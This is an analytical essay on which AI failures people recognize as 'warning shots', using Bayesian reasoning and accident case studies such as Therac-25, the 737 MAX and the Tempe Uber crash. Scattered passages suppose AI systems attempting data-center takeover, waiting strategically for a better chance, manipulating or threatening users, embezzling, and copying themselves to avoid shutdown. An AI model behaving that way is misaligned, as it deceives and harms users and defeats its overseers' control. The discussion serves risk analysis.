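# Which Kinds of AI Failure Would Be Recognized as Warning Shots

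## What counts as a warning shot

In debates about dangerous technologies, a warning shot is a failure short of catastrophe that leads relevant people to take a larger danger of the same kind seriously. The metaphor is of a soldier at a checkpoint who fires near an approaching car so that the driver will stop. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in AI safety to "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It gives the example of an AI system of roughly human intelligence that tries to take over a data center, but people stop it before it does significant harm. Its example from outside AI is the 1979 partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear risk.

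The meaning of "warning shot" matters because some people's plans depend on it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that much more significant action on AI may eventually be right, but that this would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed when he wrote. Anyone waiting for such evidence needs some idea of what it would look like, and writers who use the term disagree about this.

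### Event, evidence, recognition, response

Much of the disagreement comes from using "warning shot" for four things. The first is the event itself, such as a reactor overheating or an AI system breaking into a computer. The second is the event's value as evidence, meaning how far it should change a reasonable person's estimate of the larger danger. The third is recognition, meaning that the public, officials or developers come to see the event as evidence of a larger danger, whether or not they act. The fourth is the response, such as a law, a redesign or a halt.

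*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay against hoping for disasters, criticizes a "fantasy" in which AI causes some smaller disasters, onlookers realize that the safety advocates were right all along, and they then readily do what the advocates suggest. This story combines separate steps, each of which can fail on its own.

COVID-19 is the example that writers on AI use most often, and they classify it in opposite ways. AISafety.info suggests that it could count as a warning shot about biological risk because it exposed weaknesses in the global response to pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which argues against waiting for such events, treats it as a warning that did not work. By its figures, the pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet it finds that governments have since done surprisingly little of the obvious preventive work, such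 as stockpiling protective equipment or monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar complaint about gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more lethal or virulent. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but the supplement argues that even a remote chance of one should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025, they continued largely unrestricted, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them.

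Both works call for a halt to frontier AI development now, so they may emphasize warnings that came to nothing, but the facts they cite are compatible with AISafety.info's view. Many people can come to fear pandemics more while their governments do little about the next one. That would be a warning shot in the sense defined above, because people would have recognized the danger even though the response was poor. The pandemic also shows why the words "of the same kind" matter. It was strong evidence that a new virus could overwhelm hospitals, but much weaker evidence about deliberately designed viruses.

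### How many minds must change

The strictest well-known definition comes from Kokotajlo (2020), *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, a question posted to the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Kokotajlo first described a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. He later clarified "substantial" in an edit, requiring that more than half of the relevant people who are skeptical or dismissive at the time change their minds.

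One person replied that this was a high bar. Under this definition, COVID-19, which had then been spreading globally for a few weeks, would probably not count as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics, and there would likely never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The same person predicted plenty of lesser failures that would look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting, and expected these to make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem.

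Kokotajlo agreed that smaller warning shots were worth considering, such as ones that convince perhaps a tenth of the skeptics. He also agreed that a run of minor events that gradually persuades most of them would be just as good as a single shock and much more likely. But he still doubted that the embezzling employee would convince skeptics. He thought they would call it one bad apple, very different from taking over the world, and that an AI system would almost have to attempt a takeover to persuade half of them. He also suspected that few systems would ever make a failed attempt, because one capable enough to frighten people might wait for a better opportunity.

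The critic's view of the definition is stronger, for a reason that neither the critic nor Kokotajlo gave. If an event must persuade a set share of skeptics to count as a warning shot, the result depends on how many skeptics are left. Suppose that 90 of 100 legislators already worry about a technology. An accident that persuades four of the remaining ten fails the test, although 94 legislators now worry. If 90 of the 100 had been skeptics, an accident that persuaded 46 of them would pass, although only 56 legislators would then be worried. The share of skeptics an event persuades is worth knowing, but it is a poor test of whether the event was a warning shot. Kokotajlo may well have been right about the practical problem, which is that people can find a failure alarming and still refuse to generalize from it.

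Later writers defined warning shots more by how people respond to them. Charbel-Raphaël (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, counted a warning shot as convincing if more than half of policy-makers then want to stop AI development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* goes further and counts one as successful only if it leads to effective action. These are sensible tests for campaigners who want a particular policy. They are too broad for explaining why people see one accident as a warning and another as a blunder, because a legislature can fail to act for reasons unrelated to the accident.

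Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) argues against the whole family of definitions on the grounds that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who promise to care about a risk once there is a warning shot have promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. This charge of circularity is fair against people who are still waiting, but it applies less to past events, where we can check whether people changed their minds. People who want to wait can avoid the circularity by naming the event in advance and stating how much it would count. Charbel-Raphaël asked one researcher to do this, and the researcher answered that an AI would have to take control of a data center. Charbel-Raphaël commented that this would probably be too late.

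### Whose recognition

"Relevant people" covers at least four groups: researchers, the public, politicians and developers. One group may recognize a warning that the others miss. Researchers can see danger in something that no outsider would notice. One participant in the LessWrong discussions judged possible warning shots mainly by whether they could create consensus among experts, and thought that failures caught during a model's training could do so. Another commenter expected the public and politicians to take notice only if an event caused many deaths or a great deal of economic damage. A commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, an essay that predicts little action from legislators, suggested that leading AI developers might focus more on safety, or agree to slow their releases, without a change in the law.

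The audience also affects whether the response favors or opposes further AI development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers the case of AI-written software that lets one drone beat ten older ones. Military planners might well recognize how powerful the underlying AI had become, and then ask for more of it. The essay therefore lists "backlash", hostility toward further AI development, as a separate requirement for success. Backlash is part of the response rather than of recognition, since an officer can recognize the danger and still buy the drones.

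### What an event is worth as evidence

The second of the four things, evidential value, can be put in numbers. Take a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that some technology is dangerous, in the sense that its design makes serious accidents likely. An accident then happens. Suppose that such an accident had a 30% chance of happening by now if the technology is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe, so that it is three times as likely in the dangerous case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

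$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.06}{0.14} \approx 0.43.$$

The probability of danger has risen from 20% to about 43%. The rise comes entirely from the three-to-one ratio, which depends on how the person explains the accident. Two people who agree on every fact of the crash can therefore end up with different beliefs about the danger of flying. On a systemic reading, the accident shows a fault in the technology or in how people build and govern it, so it could recur elsewhere. On an operator-error reading, a particular person or team made a mistake that reveals little about the technology. If a tired pilot would have made the same mistake in a well-designed aircraft as in a badly designed one, the accident was equally likely either way, so the ratio is one and the estimate stays at 20%.

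The example also bears on Kokotajlo's concession about minor events. A second accident, independent of the first and with the same ratio, raises the estimate from 43% to about 69%. Someone who started at 1% is only at about 3% after one accident and needs five in total to pass 50%. Someone who attributes each accident to operator error doesn't change their estimate, however many accidents occur.

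Charbel-Raphaël reported results from a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They would raise it to 1% if an evaluation group found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own, but only to 0.25% after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The first would increase their estimate about tenfold, and the second about two and a half times. It seems odd that a test result should count for more than 100,000 deaths. One explanation, which Charbel-Raphaël considered and did not find convincing, is that the skeptics expected a disaster to provoke a strong public reaction, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. If so, their forecasts combined the disaster's value as evidence with a guess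 about the response, and the two effects can't be separated using the forecasts alone.

An event that people fully expected does little to change their minds. Someone who thinks cyberattacks will multiply whether or not AI is dangerous learns almost nothing about that danger from the next attack. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore includes unexpectedness among its criteria for a warning shot.

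### Focusing events, near misses and four features

A warning shot differs from a focusing event, a concept the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed in his work on disasters and public policy. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that brings an issue to the attention of the public and officials at the same time, whereas a warning shot changes what people believe. A hurricane can be in the news for weeks without anyone learning anything new about hurricanes, while laboratory findings that accumulate slowly may persuade researchers without ever reaching a front page. Many of the best-known accidents were both focusing events and warning shots. A focusing event can also open a short period in which reform becomes possible.

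A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People can draw opposite conclusions from near misses. Gwern gives the example of the Cold War, in which commanders several times came close to ordering a nuclear attack. Some people conclude that the world narrowly escaped disaster, while others conclude that the danger was overblown because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War. A near miss is partly good news if a safeguard that would work again prevented the harm, but not if luck did. Gwern adds that investigators of industrial disasters routinely find a string of earlier near misses that led staff to believe nothing bad would happen, a process sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

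According to Gwern, AI near misses are also easy to dismiss because they tend to look silly. Sydney, a chatbot persona in Microsoft's Bing search engine, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people laughed, set its lines to music and treated the behavior as a bug to patch.

Whether people reach a systemic reading plausibly depends on four features of a failure. Attributability is how clearly people can trace the harm to the technology itself. Visibility is how far people outside the responsible organization can see the failure and check what happened. An identifiable victim is a particular, known person harmed by the failure. Speed is how quickly the harm appears, from a sudden accident to damage spread over decades. Attributability directly affects the ratio in the worked example, while the other three may matter more for whether people pay attention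 long enough to form a view.

### A hard case: the cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies wrote that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and they "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods.

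The news was alarming, but nothing had gone wrong with the AI. The companies deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities, and the models proved very capable. Any failure was in the cryptography. It was not a near miss either, because nobody had to stop an accident in progress. The findings are almost conclusive evidence that AI can discover serious flaws in codes that people rely on. They also give reason to think that serious misuse, meaning a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm, is more likely. They provide almost no evidence about misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims or using means that its developers and users did not want, because an obedient model could find the same flaw as a disobedient one.

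Recognition was uneven. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the three US cybersecurity bodies that announced the discoveries on 2 December saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. A day later, the experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They had little information, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence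 at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government would not identify the broken encryption and that the specialists who could explain it were keeping quiet. Anthropic had been far more open in July about a smaller result. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named both targets, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

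The response began before the public understood. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. By 7 December, Soghoian was citing a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the companies shut down AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work.

Under Kokotajlo's definition, all this could count as a warning shot if it changed enough minds, because his test does not require a failure. He said that even a book might qualify in principle, though he doubted that any book would persuade enough people. A definition that starts from failure excludes the cryptography findings. This narrower definition is more useful for comparing accidents, because a report of what a model can do involves no pilot or nurse to blame, so it cannot test whether people would see a systemic problem rather than blame an individual.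 The events of July 2026 did involve a failure, because OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this was one of several breaches that led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs.

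## Attributability: when blame falls on the technology and not its operator

Every accident has many causes. An airliner might crash into the sea because a pilot pulled the controls the wrong way, a sensor froze, the airline had not yet replaced that type of sensor, and the manufacturer had chosen it. If any one of these had been different, the passengers might have lived. Naming "the cause" means choosing among them, and different people choose at different times and for different purposes.

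Company spokespeople and reporters are the first to assign blame, often within hours. Police and prosecutors look for a person who broke a law. Official investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), usually need a year or more, and by then the public has often had a culprit for months. Under the international rules for air accidents, investigators are supposed to prevent future crashes and leave blame to others. The NTSB still closes an investigation with a short statement of "probable cause", which reaches far more people than the full report.

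### Why the operator comes first

The sociologist Charles Perrow complained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that investigators tend to start by assuming that the operator failed, and stop looking once they can show it. He explained accidents by two properties of the system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely cascade, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that in such a system small faults, each harmless alone, will sooner or later combine into a disaster. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, however rare they are. During one, the operators have a false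 picture of the machine, and their mistakes look stupid only to people who already know what was wrong.

Perrow offered no good way to measure complexity or coupling, so after any disaster it is easy to say that both were high. His theory also poses a problem for warning shots. If an accident comes from many small faults interacting, there is no single defect to blame, and the operator's last action may be the only part simple enough for a headline.

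A more practical tool is what safety researchers call the substitution test, in which one asks whether another competent person in the same position, with the same information, would probably have done the same thing. If so, the error is little evidence about the individual. One can also keep the person and change the machine. These comparisons determine the ratio in the worked example above because they show whether the accident was more likely with this technology than with a safer one. Such substitutions sometimes happen in practice, and where blame fell in the cases below depended largely on whether they had.

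*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the person who takes the blame when nobody makes these comparisons. A moral crumple zone is a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system that they only partly controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here the human protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic in 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Another pushed it down, but neither pilot could feel through his stick what the other was doing. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped at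 extreme angles, where the computer treated its own readings as invalid, and started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people aboard died, four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN reported only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

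Elish traces this habit partly to law and certification rules. A US federal regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft for decades, even as computers took over more of the flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, that is the only failure under the rules. In ordinary speech, too, "human error" generally means the operator's error and not the designer's.

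The Air France pilots made a bad mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough knowledge and time to correct it. She claims that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. That is plausible, but she offers no way to measure either share, so a critic can call almost any blamed operator a crumple zone. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Someone can therefore see Flight 447 as a failure of the system without wanting to go back to flying by hand.

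### Therac-25: a fault that somebody could repeat

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), ended up with the blame instead of the operator. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or, using roughly a hundred times the current, with X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. The previous model had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam if something is out of place. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government files to reconstruct the six massive overdoses that followed between June 1985 and January 1987.

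For most of the first year, hardly anyone blamed the operators, because few accepted that the machine had overdosed a patient. A woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt "this red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician answered that this was impossible. Her oncologist at first attributed the reddening of her skin to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, when a typical dose is about 200. When he asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, its engineers replied three days later that it could not.

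AECL did investigate the second overdose, which happened seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. It could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, changed the design, and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". It also admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. After a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985, the staff considered several possible causes, including slotted trays in the machine and the heating pad she slept with, which they x-rayed to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also raised the possibility of an overdose with AECL, but their physicist later explained that they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault after the improvement in safety that AECL had reported. AECL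 replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although there had already been two.

Events in Tyler, Texas, changed how people explained the Therac-25's failures. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, noticed the mistake, and moved the cursor up to correct it. The screen showed that the beam was ready. She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed, as operators did many times a day. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, over an area of about a centimeter. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not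 reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical fault in the hospital. An independent engineering firm found no such fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. That patient died within three weeks, and the first Tyler patient died in August.

At this point the operator could have been blamed, since the same woman had been at the controls both times and had mistyped both times. But she remembered exactly what she had done, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked at the machine and found that the malfunction appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. The software needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. If an operator changed the mode during that time, the turntable could end up in position for electrons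 while the beam was still set for X-rays, and the program did not check whether the two agreed. Slow typists never triggered the malfunction, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured 25,000 rads on its own machine, and within three weeks the FDA had declared the Therac-25 defective.

Hager's discovery ruled out the individual operator as the explanation, because anyone who typed quickly enough got the same result. Soon afterward, by luck, the older Therac-20 provided a comparison between machines, because it contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that each new class kept blowing fuses, and he traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the prescription. Even clumsier operators had triggered the same bug, but it only shut the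 machine down because the Therac-20 still had its hardware protection. This unusually clean comparison shows that the danger came from AECL's decision to rely on software alone.

Elish adds that the press learned of the accidents late, after others had assigned the fault. The *New York Times* article she quotes, which attributed a death to a "computer mistake", appeared in June 1986, a year after the first overdose and ten weeks after Hager's experiment. She also points out that the operator could not have known anything was wrong, while the Air France pilots were surrounded by alarms. Both points seem right, although the slow discovery helped only because somebody kept investigating. In Yakima the delay nearly left the case unresolved, since the staff had recorded the cause as unknown and reopened the matter only after a second overdose there in January 1987.

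The second Yakima overdose came from a different software error. Leveson and Turner therefore call the popular account, that a bug caused the accidents, "misleading and dangerous". AECL fixed one flaw after another and the machine remained unsafe, because the underlying problems were the company's development practices, the machine's missing interlocks and the company's poor handling of complaints. Blaming the technology can be as shallow as blaming the operator if investigators stop at the first fault they find.

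A repeatable fault can persuade people even when nobody has been injured and no official is investigating. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a test from September 2020, in which a Twitter user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software cropped each image to fit, and both times it kept McConnell. Other users ran the same test with other faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter dropped the algorithm and said it had been wrong to use any algorithm for the task. The test spread partly because the posts simplified the problem. Shaffer Shane observes that they attributed the racism to the algorithm itself and left out the more complicated arrangement of people and systems around it.

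### Boeing 737 MAX: the second crash

Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had given this model software called MCAS, which moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors on each flight, and on Flight 610 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who could not keep the aircraft under control.

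Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no reason to know about it. People inclined to blame the airline could still point to several facts. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor. Lion Air's engineers had just installed it, and Indonesia's investigators found no reliable record that they had tested it. The evening before the crash, another crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault. Helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they had followed a standard checklist, switched off the motor that drives the tail, and landed safely. It looked like a substitution test that the second crew had failed. When the Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings in November, Boeing responded by pointing to the maintenance history and the earlier crew's success.

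The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots of the checklist and allowed the aircraft to keep flying. In December 2018, its own staff estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. The FAA judged that the reminder would contain the risk while Boeing prepared a fix. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later.

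On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and European regulators did the same on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review so far showed "no systemic performance issues". The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March. By then, refined satellite data showed that Flight 302 had followed an erratic path similar to that of Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX that had crashed in October 2018, and wreckage from the site suggested that the tail had been set to push the nose down.

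The second crash involved the same aircraft model but a different airline, continent, pilots and mechanics. Separate local failures could still explain the two crashes, but one shared fault is much more likely, given that they happened less than five months apart on a model that had been in service for under two years. The likelihood ratio had been open to argument after the first crash, but the second largely settled it before any investigator had finished a report.

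The Ethiopian crash also discredited the remedy, a checklist that had pilots switch off the motor that adjusts the tail. The pilots flew after the FAA had issued its reminder, and according to the preliminary report of April 2019 they did switch off the motor. By then they were flying too fast to turn the backup hand wheel. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Of the three crews known to have faced this failure, only the one with an extra pilot saved its aircraft.

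The operator-error explanation never disappeared entirely. The Ethiopian crew had left the engines at takeoff power, which made the aircraft harder to control, and American and French investigators later complained, perhaps rightly, that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But the Indonesian investigators' final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, which included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react and its reliance on a single sensor as well as failures by maintenance staff and crew. Regulators no longer thought that training was enough. Before US airlines could fly the model again, after a grounding of some twenty months, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit how often and how hard it could act, and the FAA also required new simulator training.

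### Tempe: two verdicts on one death

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

The first headlines were about a self-driving car that had killed someone. Then the police released video from two cameras in the car, one showing the road and the other showing the driver glancing down at her lap until just before the impact. Elish describes how television and websites looped the clips and coverage shifted to the driver. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. It later emerged that her phone had been streaming a television show.

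In a preliminary report two months after the crash, the NTSB said that Uber's software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly, and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever it was driving. In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB added that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A few months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

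The NTSB named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, the well-documented tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's light oversight of testing. The courts had fewer options. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of probation.

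Elish wrote when charges were still a possibility, and the outcome fits her concept well. It isn't a pure case, though, because the driver's whole job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it. The result of the substitution test is mixed. Many people asked to supervise a car for hours would lose concentration, and a company that knows this should plan for it, but fewer people would stream a show.

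The Tempe crash lacked most of the factors that had shifted blame onto the machine in other cases. No second Uber car killed someone under a different driver, and no outsider could rerun the software, as Hager had done with the Therac-25. The NTSB investigated independently, but it released its full findings twenty months after the video came out. By then the driver's downward glance was the best-known fact about the crash, and the NTSB itself named her first in its account of the cause. A similar argument over human error followed when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

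### One product, one firm or the whole technology

Once people accept that a machine was at fault, they still have to decide how much else is suspect. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX but not older 737s. Congressional investigators later also faulted Boeing's management and the FAA's practice of letting Boeing's employees do much of its certification work, but few people concluded that automated flight was a mistake. After the Tempe crash, Toyota and Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads, but the head of Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, said he was confident its technology would have handled the same situation.

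*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants in all, on how far people generalize from such failures. In a typical study, participants read a news story, usually based on a real event, about someone who lost government benefits because of a miscalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing similar work elsewhere, usually in another state, was to make a similar mistake, and the second group rated another person. The scale ran from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

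| Subject of the story and sample | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 online participants | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud, 202 people in computing and technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, 502 online participants | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
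| Family benefits, 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints, 200 online participants | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The gap appeared every time, even in the fourth study, where both groups had read that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations are wrong in any case. It was as large among people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge as among those who scored badly.

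Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are. Participants in the fourth study did rate algorithms as much more similar to one another, and this statistically accounted for most of the gap. In a further experiment, some participants also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. Their rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.45 for a person. Waymo made this kind of argument after Tempe, and the result suggests that it can work.

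Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants who read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who made the final decision, rated an error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone. That is reasonable if the person catches mistakes. But people in this position often don't, as in the Air France and Tempe cases, so a supervisor who adds little safety may still reassure the public and may later take the blame.

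In one of the smaller studies, 299 participants each read about an error by an algorithm, a person or a brand. They expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). They mostly assumed that humans had caused the brand's mistake. A company that presents an AI failure as a corporate lapse may therefore keep the damage from spreading as far as it would if the company blamed the software.

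A second team has since found the same basic effect. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings, and in each of them people generalized more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. The team attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes, rather than a belief that all AI systems are alike. Both explanations may be partly true. To limit the damage, a developer should stress how its own system differs if people think that AI systems are all alike, and show that it has corrected the fault if they think that AI can't learn.

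Participants in these experiments were told that the algorithm made the error, whereas in Marietta, Jakarta and Tempe that was in dispute. The effects are also modest, often half a point to a point on a seven-point scale, and they concern systems that do similar jobs. The researchers did not ask whether a failed benefits calculator made participants more worried about AI in general. Some of the generalizing may also be reasonable, because software repeats its errors exactly and developers reuse it, as AECL did between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Longoni and colleagues think that inferring from one system's failure that others will fail may be unwarranted for government systems, because different contractors build them. The inference is easier to defend for today's AI products, many of which run on models from the same few companies.

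People's anger follows a different pattern from their expectations. In an experiment with 250 participants, Qin, Zhou and Zhong's *Why human mistakes hurt more?* found that errors by humans provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI at both levels of severity tested. Earlier studies reviewed by Longoni and colleagues found that when an algorithm is responsible, people are less outraged by discrimination and forgive a brand more readily. An accident involving both a person and a machine can therefore leave the public angry at the person and wary of the machine. That would help explain how the Tempe crash could lead to a driver's prosecution and also prompt other companies to reassure people hurriedly about their cars.

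De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people tend to blame AI first, which seems to contradict Elish. Much probably depends on whether anyone is at the controls. One of his examples is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver fled, yet most of the attention went to Cruise. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, partly because officials said it had misled them about the dragging.

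After a Cruise car dragged someone, Waymo kept carrying passengers on the same streets. Waymo's cars used similar technology and had no such accident, so regulators could treat the failure as a problem with Cruise. If a Waymo car had dragged someone too, it would have been much harder to blame only Cruise.

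## Visibility: when outsiders can see the failure

Fritz Hager could show that the Therac-25 was faulty because the machine was in his own hospital. People who doubt a company's explanation often don't have that kind of access. A failure's visibility to outsiders is separate from its severity, the amount of harm done. Two pairs of nuclear accidents show how much visibility and severity can differ.

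### Three Mile Island and Church Rock

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, because it showed the electrical command rather than the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

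The roughly two million people around the plant received an average dose of about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors, reported that several studies had found that the accident demoralized residents and plant workers but had a negligible effect on their physical health.

The accident nevertheless held the country's attention for days. Hundreds of reporters came to Harrisburg, a state capital within a few hours' drive of New York and Washington. On the first afternoon, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told them that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Nobody yet knew that about half the core had melted. Workers learned this in the 1980s, after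 they had lowered cameras into the reactor.

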